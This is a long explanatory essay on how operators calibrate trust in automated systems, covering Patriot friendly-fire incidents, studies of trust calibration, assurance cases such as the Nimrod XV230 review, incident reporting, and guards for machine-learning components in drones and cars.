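Mistaken Patriot fire in Iraq killed the Tornado crew in March 2003. Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US Army credited Patriot with hitting nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign.

The crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked complete information about the air traffic around them. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on general threats rather than the threats in Iraq or recognising false alarms.

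John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He puts much of the blame on the organisation, which had automated the work without thinking hard enough about what was left for the crew. Testing had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft. Crews practised set drills, which taught them to operate the equipment but not to judge when it might be wrong, and the Army moved people to new posts before they could become experts. A Defense Science Board task force similarly reported in 2005 that training had taught operators to trust the software.

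This looks like a failure of functional specificity. Patriot was good at hitting missiles but much worse at identifying what it had detected, and success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other. The rarity of real missiles made the problem worse. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Iraq fired only a couple of dozen missiles, so even a small rate of misclassification could produce more false alarms than there were real missiles.

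It is less clear that the crew who fired on the Tornado personally overtrusted their equipment. They might have fired even if they only half believed the computer, because they thought a missile was about to hit them and had no time to check. The people who wrote the training and rules of engagement, however, had years to compare the system's reputation with its test results. Hawley wanted the Army to rethink the operators' role as well as their training. But a crew facing a heavy missile attack may not have time to exercise more control.

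### How researchers measure calibration

After a fatal accident, investigators can compare an operator's trust with what the system did. Experimenters need a similar comparison, but critics say many don't make one. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found that the way studies measured trust calibration often limited what could be concluded from them.

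Some studies still assess whether trust is calibrated without measuring how well the system performs. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, users judged for themselves whether their trust matched the system's performance, and the researchers did not measure that performance. A user who badly overtrusts a system will presumably say that her trust is about right. *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* reports a "trust calibration index" that subtracts people's intention to check an AI system's answers from their intention to rely on them. The index may be a fair measure of caution, but it can't show whether the caution is justified. *Beyond checking*, a paper on AI in universities, points out that nobody can call a decision to rely on an answer calibrated without some standard for how good the answer was.

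Even researchers who measure both trust and performance may not be measuring them on the same scale. We can't tell from an average rating of 5.72 out of 7 whether Ebinger's drivers trusted the car too much. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that compares an estimate of a user's trust with an AI system's benchmark score. In its logs, every session began with the user classed as undertrusting, before the user and the system had interacted, because of how the software had set the two numbers.

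*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The study showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions and measured the gap between their trust and the system's performance. The set of lesions that people saw explained about 6 per cent of the variation in their trust in individual assessments, but about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed differences in quality. But the gap may have varied simply because the system's performance did, without anyone noticing. If everyone's trust stayed at 70 per cent, they would overtrust the system on a set where it scored 60 per cent and undertrust it on one where it scored 80.

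*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that studies treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the system's advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust, their reliance doesn't always fall to match, although only one of the six deliberately exposed people to errors. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026), a simulator study of 30 young men, found almost no relationship between changes in where drivers looked, how well they recognised hazards and how fast they braked, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

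Better measures count separately how often people rightly switch to the system's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded participants' own answers before showing them the advice. Nearly half of the 22 used those answers to make both counts. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 80 right alone, while an AI system gets 90 right. In 18 cases she is wrong and the system is right, and in 8 it is the other way round. After seeing the advice, she corrects 15 of her 18 mistakes but abandons 6 of her 8 correct answers. Her final score of 89 looks excellent, but the separate counts show that she usually gives in to the system when it is wrong and she is right.

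Researchers could ask operators to express their trust as a probability, as meteorologists do with their forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. None of the studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed used a formal analysis of this kind.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibrating trust makes sense only when a problem has settled goals and a right answer. Their example is a hiker whose software correctly identifies the shortest path, which turns out to have no shelter from a storm. The objection matters more for a doctor deciding how aggressively to treat a frail patient than for an operator whose train has to stop before the buffers.

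### Why experience can't calibrate trust in rare failures

Forecasters can become well calibrated because they find out every day whether they were right, but operators of very reliable systems almost never find out. A 30-year career without a failure barely distinguishes a system that fails once in a million hours from one that is ten times safer. An operator therefore can't learn from her own experience how much more to trust the safer system. If her trust does match the difference in safety, she has either been lucky or relied on evidence that other people gathered.

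Operators find it just as hard to tell from experience that a system has become worse. Suppose a faulty update raises its failure rate from once in a million hours to once in 100,000. An operator who uses it for 1,500 hours over the next year still has a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no failure, compared with 99.85 per cent before the update.

People struggle to match their trust to a system's accuracy even when failures are common. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or blue, with advice from an automated assistant. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy either rose from 50 per cent, which is no better than chance, to 100 per cent, or fell from 100 to 50. The participants learned the right answer after every image. Those who started with the accurate assistant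 trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust followed the changes in accuracy, and their self-confidence hardly moved.

Drivers in Ebinger's study reacted at once, perhaps because a swerving car is hard to miss, whereas a gradual change in accuracy is noticeable only to someone who counts the errors. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people had to report unannounced losses in accuracy of 5 or 10 percentage points. They were more likely to report a loss if it was larger or if they had monitored the aid for longer, but small losses were harder to detect in an aid that started at 90 per cent accuracy than in one that started at 75. Even counting errors would not always have helped, because an aid that is 90 per cent accurate makes about 10 errors in 100 trials but could easily make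 15 by chance, which is the average for one that has fallen to 85.

### Simulated failures, displayed confidence and known limits

Practising unexpected faults in a simulator helps operators to recognise and handle them, at least soon afterwards. It does not teach them how often the real system fails, because the instructor decides how often faults occur in the simulator. An airline pilot may practise engine failures every six months and never have one in the air. The practice can still calibrate her confidence in her own response, and Lee and Moray's work suggests that her decision to take over depends on that confidence as well as on her trust in the automation.

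To calibrate their trust through experience, operators also need to find out whether the system was right. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over their 15 cases, but the participants never learned which of the AI system's assessments were correct. Because they had little chance to learn, this result is weak evidence that experience in general doesn't improve calibration.

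Designers can also have the system display how confident it is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator with an aid that advised them on how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their response when its advice was wrong. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers use a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers who were shown how well the car could cope trusted it less and took over faster when they had to, but they also spent less time watching the road. However, Raees and Papangelis, citing one study, list showing an AI system's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

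A confidence display can improve temporal specificity by showing the operator that the next minute is riskier than the last. It helps only if the displayed confidence falls before or during the failure. A display based on the Royal Majesty's two position estimates would have shown high confidence until the ship ran aground, because the estimates agreed the whole way. An operator can learn from experience that a display is wrong about ice or snow, but not that it is wrong about failures that almost never happen.

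Teaching operators about known limits is more promising. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 drivers different descriptions of a cruise control system that kept its distance from the car ahead, then had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Drivers who had read an accurate account of its limits trusted it steadily more over time, even when they encountered those limits. Trust fell among drivers whose description omitted them. This suggests that manufacturers can admit to a system's weaknesses without deterring people from using it.

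Such information doesn't always work. Some of Ventura's participants learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI system's assessment. Their calibration differed from that of participants given the least information in three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy, but not consistently. After allowing for differences between the groups, the researchers found no clear effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire.

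Beggiato and Krems also found that drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. This is a serious problem for rare failures, because the limits an operator most needs to remember may not come up for decades. Regular training can remind her of them, but only if someone has identified them and put them in the manual. Training could not have prepared 737 MAX pilots for MCAS in October 2018, because Boeing had not told the airlines about it.

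## Assurance and the people who vouch for a system

A nurse can't read the software in a drug pump, and she would learn little about its rarest failures from using it for 30 years. Nearly everything she believes about its safety comes from the engineers who designed it, the regulator who approved it, the hospital that bought it and the technician who services it. She may still be justified in relying on it, as a patient can reasonably take a medicine without knowing any chemistry.

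### Relying on other people's checks

The nurse's justification is an argument with four premises:

1. Competent people examined the pump.
2. They were independent enough of its maker to find and report bad news.
3. Their conclusion covers the version on her ward and the way she uses it.
4. News of later changes and incidents will reach her.

If all four are true, she has good reason to rely on the pump within the limits the examiners set. But any one of them can be false while the others are true.

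Examiners can miss dangers by checking the wrong things. In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. One had passed a red signal that other drivers had passed by mistake eight times in about six years. British railway companies already had to argue in writing that their operations were safe, and auditors checked whether the companies followed these documents. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who told the public inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He suspected that some auditors lacked the skill, and said that they seldom asked whether the documents themselves were adequate.

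Independence matters because an examiner who depends on the maker may hesitate to report a problem and may also share the maker's blind spots. Suppose the maker and the examiner each overlook one dangerous fault in ten. If they do so independently, one in 100 gets past both. If the examiner only reads the maker's report, she will miss nearly everything the maker missed, and about one in ten will get through. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that assessors normally review the developers' work without repeating it, though they may commission their own analyses. The FAA delegated part of the review of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

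A sound examination may also have covered different conditions from the operator's. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a study of software that classifies skin lesions. The software was more accurate than clinicians on images like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell significantly on other images. A doctor whose patients or camera differ from those in the study can't assume the favourable result applies to her clinic.

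The last premise failed near Washington in 1974. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

A nurse who is 95 per cent confident of each of the four premises should be less confident of the whole argument. In the worst case her doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 20 per cent, leaving her 80 per cent confident that all four are true. She can check some of the premises more easily than she can check a failure rate. For example, she can compare the software version on the pump's screen with the one the hospital approved, and notice whether anyone ever answers the ward's fault reports.

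### A small assurance case for an infusion pump

Other people can check the examiners' reasoning only if somebody writes it down. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". By that definition, even an experienced engineer who feels sure of a pump must give grounds for that confidence. The claim must also be specific, because nobody can test a statement as vague as "the pump is safe".

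The US Food and Drug Administration began asking infusion pump makers for assurance cases in 2010, after receiving about 56,000 reports of pump problems in five years. A real case can run to hundreds of pages. A very small example, with invented figures, might start with the claim that a pump running version 4 of its software, on an adult ward, gives a dangerous overdose no more than once in a million hours. The supporting argument is that an overdose can begin in three ways, and that each has a safeguard that rarely fails.

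| How an overdose could begin | How often | Safeguard | Safeguard fails | Overdoses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse enters a dangerous dose | Once in 10,000 hours | The pump refuses doses above the drug's limit | 1 time in 200 | 0.5 |
| The software runs the pump too fast | Once in 10,000 hours | A separate monitor stops the motor | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The nurse removes the tube with its hand clamp open | Once in 5,000 hours | A spring clamp closes the tube | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.2 |
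| Total | | | | 0.8 |

The evidence for the monitor and the spring clamp might be 3,000 trials of each without a failure, which supports a limit of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. For the dose limits, 600 trials would be enough. Running the software for 30,000 hours without a wrong rate would support its error figure, and the figures for nurses' mistakes would have to come from observing nurses on real wards. The case also rests on the assumptions that pharmacists keep the dose limits up to date, that the ward buys tubing that fits the clamp, and that a technician tests the monitor every year.

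Adding up the last column makes sense only if the table lists every way an overdose could begin. Bloomfield and Rushby would call that assumption a side-claim, and it needs its own evidence, such as a careful hazard analysis. Multiplying along each row assumes that whatever starts the problem doesn't also disable the safeguard.

Suppose an engineer notices that the software and the monitor read the same flow sensor, and that this sensor causes one in 50 of the software's errors. The monitor will miss at least those errors, so the software contributes about 2 overdoses per million hours and the claim is false. The monitor passed all 3,000 trials because the testers used a working sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to keep a claim about what they measured, such as the 3,000 successful trials, separate from the useful claim they draw from it. Here the trial results were correct, but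 they didn't support the claim about the monitor's performance on the ward.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of an assurance case involved an old Royal Air Force aircraft, Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The fire began in part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

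In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, and should have exposed the fire hazard.

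The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each organisation failed to address the hazard. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

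All four premises of the argument for relying on others failed. People who may well have been competent did not examine the aircraft properly, and the adviser was independent in name but asked no useful questions. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft generally described them as designed, ignoring the effects of age. Information did not spread well either. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the review says should have been a "wake up call". Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, knew that the safety case existed.

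The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case mostly assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were filling in forms to support a conclusion they already held. Haddon-Cave found the same attitude in military safety cases generally, which were also needlessly long and obscurely worded. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of these safety cases, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

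Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for danger, and making them short, readable and proportionate to the risk. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who know the aircraft from flying and maintaining it. He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority, so that the people closest to the aircraft would not have the final say.

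### Searching for reasons the argument might be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposed a stricter kind of assurance case, designed largely for new technology such as autonomous vehicles. It also addresses the confirmation bias that ruined the Nimrod case. In each step of the argument, the lower claims must guarantee the higher one. If they only make it likely, a condition is missing, and that gap could hide a dangerous flaw.

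The people who write the safety case must also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which suggest that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt it. A series of real overdoses would rebut the claim about the pump, while discovering the shared sensor would undercut the argument for it. The writers record the doubts they have answered, so that an assessor with the same worry can see how they dealt with it. Before they finish, they must refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

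Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. By this test, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weak evidence that it was safe. A fleet that loses an aircraft to a fuel fire once a century, on average, has a 74 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a loss. Someone who initially thought the fleet was equally likely to have this design or a perfectly safe one would be only 57 per cent sure it had the safe one after 30 years without a loss. The Nimrod evidence was weaker still, because the permanent refuelling equipment that probably caused the fire dated only from about 1989.

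A single number can be a misleading summary of confidence in an assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of doubts resolved out of all those identified, such as 9 out of 10. Every doubt counts equally, so a spelling mistake in the manual has the same weight as a fuel leak beside a hot pipe. More elaborate scores have problems too. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases, and Rushby (2017) reports that all of them could produce implausible results.

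Assurance 2.0 might have saved XV230, but it's hard to be sure. A rule against leaving hazards open would have stopped BAE Systems from presenting its work as finished, but the project team could have satisfied the same rule by accepting the risk of fire as tolerable, which is more or less what it did. Recording doubts helps only if somebody competent reads them and has the authority to ground the aircraft.

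### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, warn in *Safety Cases* that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" because it has so little evidence that its methods work. The main review they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews with people describing their own practice. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes.

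Serious accidents are so rare that it is almost impossible to test directly whether assurance cases prevent them. Suppose one system in 100 has a serious accident during its life, and assurance cases halve that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 systems with assurance cases and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and they would wait decades for the results. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that industries develop safety cases in very different ways, so a result from nuclear power might not apply to hospitals.

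Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They think it is more useful to ask when assurance cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed rules that every manufacturer must follow. The money for an assurance case usually comes out of other safety work, so a case that does no harm in itself may still make a system less safe.

Researchers could more easily test the steps by which an assurance case is supposed to help. For instance, they could plant faults in a design and see whether reviewers find more of them with a case than with ordinary documents. Habli and colleagues also suggest observing engineers at work, because much of the benefit may come from thinking hard about the system while writing the case. If so, software that writes the case automatically could remove that benefit while producing a better-looking document.

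For now, an operator can treat a good assurance case as a reason to believe its claim, because its reasoning and evidence are open to inspection. The mere existence of a case is a much weaker reason, since there was also one for XV230, the RAF Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006.

### Trust in people and confidence in a record

An operator who relies on a maker or a regulator is judging people as well as equipment. The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist argue that these judgements have different bases. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to others because they seem to share one's values or intentions, and confidence as a belief, based on experience or evidence, that things will happen as expected. A nurse may trust a regulator because she thinks it puts patients before manufacturers, and have confidence in a pump because it has worked for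 years. Lee and See's definition of trust covers both.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had used "trust" and "confidence" differently in 1988. In his account, people have confidence when they don't consider any alternative, as when they leave home in the morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, and they regret the choice if it turns out badly. By this definition a hospital trusts the maker of its pumps, because it could have bought others. The nurse who has to use them may only have confidence in them, like an airman ordered to fly in a Nimrod. It seems fair to expect the hospital and the air force, which had a choice, to examine the assurance case more closely than the nurse or the airman.

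Earle and Siegrist's distinction matters for rare failures, because no maker has a long enough record to show directly that its equipment almost never fails. People then rely on their opinion of the maker. Earle and Siegrist also argue that this opinion affects how people interpret a record, so an accident may look like bad luck when it happens to a company they like. However, shared values are poor evidence of competence. Nearly everybody who worked on the Nimrod safety case presumably wanted the crews to be safe, but the safety case was still flawed.

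A better basis for trusting people is how they have handled bad news. Airbus told airlines about the vulnerable A320 software four weeks after the JetBlue flight pitched down. Boeing took nearly two years to tell its other customers about the VNAV quirk that WestJet had reported. A pilots' union could collect many such cases in a few years, without waiting for a crash. It would have to account for differences in urgency, which was greater in the A320 case because people had been hurt. It would also have to consider whether a company that announces many faults is unusually open or has more faults.

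### Keeping assurance up to date after approval

Operators use a system for decades after regulators approve it. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), engineers traditionally expect the assurance case to stay much the same during that time, and see a need to change it as a sign that it was wrong from the beginning. Denney and colleagues are instead developing assurance cases that engineers revise using measurements taken while the system is in use.

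Assumptions about people are especially likely to go out of date. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue that mistaken assumptions about how people interact with advanced technology often lead to breakdowns. They expect some of the assumptions behind a system to fail once it is in use, and want engineers to monitor those assumptions throughout the system's life.

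Their method uses two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. Assessors use them to examine how a design helps people anticipate and control events in various scenarios, and to record the conditions under which each assumption about people holds. They can repeat this at planned points and whenever something in service suggests that an assumption has failed.

On the imaginary ward, the pump's dose limits stop all but one dangerous entry in 200. Suppose the pump also lets nurses select "unlisted drug", which turns the limits off. Busy nurses find this quicker, and within a year they do it for one infusion in 20. If mistakes are equally common on those infusions, at least one dangerous entry in 20 now goes unchecked. The expected number of overdoses rises from 0.8 to more than 5 per million hours, although nobody has altered the pump. The hospital could count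 how often nurses choose that option and discover the problem before anyone was hurt.

Few organisations seem to work this way yet. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, finds that such updated cases are still rarely used in practice. A case can show that people's work has changed only if it described how they worked in the first place. But when Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous technology, only one, on software for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system.

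Operators often notice such changes first, so reporting incidents is their main contribution to assurance. After the TWA crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the FAA usually will not penalise them for an unintentional violation they report promptly. The Nimrod Review similarly recommended a "reporting culture" and a "just culture", one that doesn't punish people for honest mistakes.

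Even a modest willingness to report makes a large difference. Suppose a dangerous quirk appears 40 times a year across a fleet. If pilots report 1 per cent of these events, the chance of at least one report within a year is 33 per cent. If they report 5 per cent, it is 87 per cent. A single clear report can show that an assumption is false, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens, because it also depends on how willing people are to write them.

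### What operators should be told

The people who run a system need to know some of what is in its assurance case, especially the system's limits, assumptions and known faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think that end users should be able to see the case, because it explains why the system is safe and where and how to use it. They also expect assessors to provide a short "sentencing statement", because assurance cases are often very large.

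Manufacturers can reasonably worry about overloading operators with information. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and came within about 60 feet of the ground before climbing away. They had mistaken the taxiway for their runway because they had forgotten or overlooked that the parallel runway was closed. The airline had disclosed the closure, but on page 8 of a 27-page briefing, where it did the pilots little good.

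This is a reason to choose carefully what to tell each person. A nurse needs to know the facts about a pump that would change what she does, and whoever can keep an assumption true should be told about it.

| Person | What to tell them about the pump |
|---|---|
| Nurse | It doesn't check the dose if you select "unlisted drug" |
| Pharmacist | Its dose limits protect patients only while you keep them up to date |
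| Technician | Its monitor could fail without anyone noticing, so test it every year |
| Buyer | Its spring clamp works only with certain tubing |

By the same test, airline engineers needed to know that radiation could corrupt the A320's flight-control data, because they could replace the software. Pilots could do little about it in flight. A description of MCAS, however, would have helped 737 MAX pilots recognise why the nose kept dropping. Anyone who wants more detail should still be able to look it up, since a summary can leave out something that later matters.

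Somebody has to decide what operators don't need to know. Boeing decided that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, while it also wanted to keep their training short. A manufacturer with that kind of interest shouldn't make the decision alone. Haddon-Cave's proposal to involve operators in writing the case would help, because they know which facts they would use. Manufacturers could also test a briefing on crews in a simulator before issuing it, to see whether the crews remember the important limit when they need it.

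## Systems that learn from data

A pump manufacturer can warn nurses that selecting "unlisted drug" turns off the dose limits, because one of its engineers wrote that rule. Instead of writing rules, engineers who use machine learning choose a type of model, usually a neural network, and run a training program that tries it on many examples. When the network gives a wrong answer, the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, of which there may be billions. The engineers hope a network that does well on the examples will also do well on similar cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no strong method can guarantee this.

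### Why the usual grounds for belief are weaker

Tests alone can't show that a system almost never fails, so most of the confidence in a critical system comes from checking its design against a specification. A learned component has no full specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) explains that the training examples take its place. These examples are always incomplete, because nobody can collect one for every possible input. Even careful engineers can't avoid this problem. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) argues that perhaps the main reason for using machine learning is that nobody can write the desired behaviour down as explicit rules. For example, no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image.

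Engineers can print out every weight in a network, but they can't work out from those weights what it will do with a new image. Its answers may depend on something irrelevant. The National Academies committee describes software that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would have passed any test in which all of the bears and none of the dogs stood in snow.

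The error rate also depends on the mix of cases, because training tends to make systems more accurate on common ones. Suppose a diagnostic system misdiagnoses 1 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones. In a hospital where 2 per cent of cases are rare, it misdiagnoses about 1.4 per cent of patients. In a hospital where 20 per cent are rare, the same software misdiagnoses 4.8 per cent.

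Retraining can change the system's behaviour anywhere, because the training program may adjust any of the weights. Suppose an old version misreads 100 of 10,000 test images and a new version misreads 60, but 20 of those 60 are images the old version got right. A doctor who has learned where the old version goes wrong won't expect those 20 mistakes. Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally in 2019 that, for this reason, an update could make an AI system more accurate but make its users perform worse.

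All six of the beliefs an operator needs become harder to justify:

- **It does its job often enough.** Statistical tests work on learned software too, so they can support a modest failure rate. A very low rate also requires confidence in the design, which is hard to get.
- **It does nothing harmful besides.** Analysts can list the commands that would be dangerous, but they can't read the network to rule those commands out.
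- **Its designers planned for present conditions.** They may have specified daytime motorways, yet trained the system on very few images with low sun.
- **It will show when it fails.** An ordinary classifier gives an answer even for a kind of image it never met in training, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one.
- **The operator can take over in time.** This is harder if she can't predict which situations will cause trouble.
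- **The makers are competent and pass on what they know.** Even competent and candid makers may not know the system's most dangerous weakness.

### Two ways to assure a learned system

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches in the 2025 revision of their report on assuring AI, which they call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. In the dependability perspective, developers place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check what it does. Engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain quality in a similar way. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the learned part itself deserve trust through careful training, testing and analysis.

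Most real systems fall between the two, and the important difference among them is how much the assurance case relies on the learned part working properly. Some practitioners rely on it very little. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) quotes one, who modernises companies' software, as saying "I don't trust AI at all". He relies on human checks, risk assessments and quality controls outside the model.

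### How a guard works

Suppose a learned program flies a delivery drone that must stay within a fixed area, known as a geofence. A conventional guard can keep it there in four steps:

1. A monitor measures the drone's position and speed several times a second, using ordinary navigation equipment.
2. It calculates how much room the drone would need to stop. The drone is inside its safe envelope as long as the boundary is further away than that.
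3. While the drone is inside the envelope, the guard leaves the learned program in control.
4. If the drone reaches the edge of the envelope, the guard cuts off the learned program's commands and switches to a simple controller that brakes and hovers.

The room needed is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* the time the guard takes to react, *a* the braking rate and *e* an allowance for errors in the measured position. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, braking at 4 metres per second squared and an allowance of 5 metres, the drone needs 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. At half that speed it needs 22.5 metres.

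Suppose a neural network flies a drone, and a small separate program, the guard, keeps the drone inside its permitted area. Engineers don't have to know why the network might fly towards the boundary. If it does so once in 100 hours, and the guard fails on one such occasion in 10,000, the drone will leave its area about once in a million hours. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that failure rate for the guard with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can also check the guard line by line because it is small, which they can't usefully do with a neural network.

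The calculation assumes that whatever causes the learned program to fail doesn't also cause the guard to fail. If both get the drone's position from the same satellite receiver, one false reading could send the drone over the boundary while the guard calculates that the drone is well inside it. The Royal Majesty's autopilot failed to detect the ship's drift for much the same reason.

A guard also protects against only the hazards it measures. This drone could hit a crane inside its permitted area, or hover over a crowd until its battery ran out. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that checks and emergency actions add complexity and can introduce new hazards.

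Railways already use this arrangement. The interlocking stops Automatic Route Setting from sending trains along conflicting routes, and it would do the same for a learned program that took over the route-setting. Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for instance, doesn't need sophisticated software to recognise pedestrians.

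### When the guard has to recognise what is ahead

A guard is harder to build for a car on ordinary streets, because it needs information about where other people are. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the driving software into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which chooses what the car does. Conventional software can check an action against that model using the physics of speed and braking. But if learned perception has missed a pedestrian, the guard will allow a manoeuvre that kills her.

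A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how perception can fail. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again. It alternated between those two for about a second, then classified her as a bicycle, then as "unknown", then as a bicycle again. Because the category kept changing, the software never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard that relied on the same perception data would have made the same mistake.

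The car, a Volvo, had its own cruder emergency braking system, which might have saved the woman but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Volvo had simulated the crash with this system on, varying the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, but they suggest that a safeguard can be useful without identifying an object.

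Emergency braking has serious limits as the only guard. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Sudden braking can also cause a crash with the car behind. A car that braked for every piece of litter would be unusable, but a system designed to ignore small objects may also fail to brake for a child.

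Bloomfield and Rushby's first answer is diversity, which means adding a second, different perception system. It might use other sensors and training examples, and its task can be simpler. The main system must distinguish a cyclist from a lamp post to predict how the object will move, while the second only has to keep the car away from anything solid. A conventional system backs up both.

| Layer | Learned perception? | Response to the box | What engineers need to claim |
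|---|---|---|---|
| Main driving system | Yes | Classifies it as cardboard and prepares to drive over it | It drives well |
| Safety system | Yes, built differently | Treats it as an obstruction and changes lane | The backup rarely has to act |
| Emergency backup | No | Brakes hard as the car gets close | The car won't hit it |

Nuclear power stations use similar layers. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the first two are not enough.

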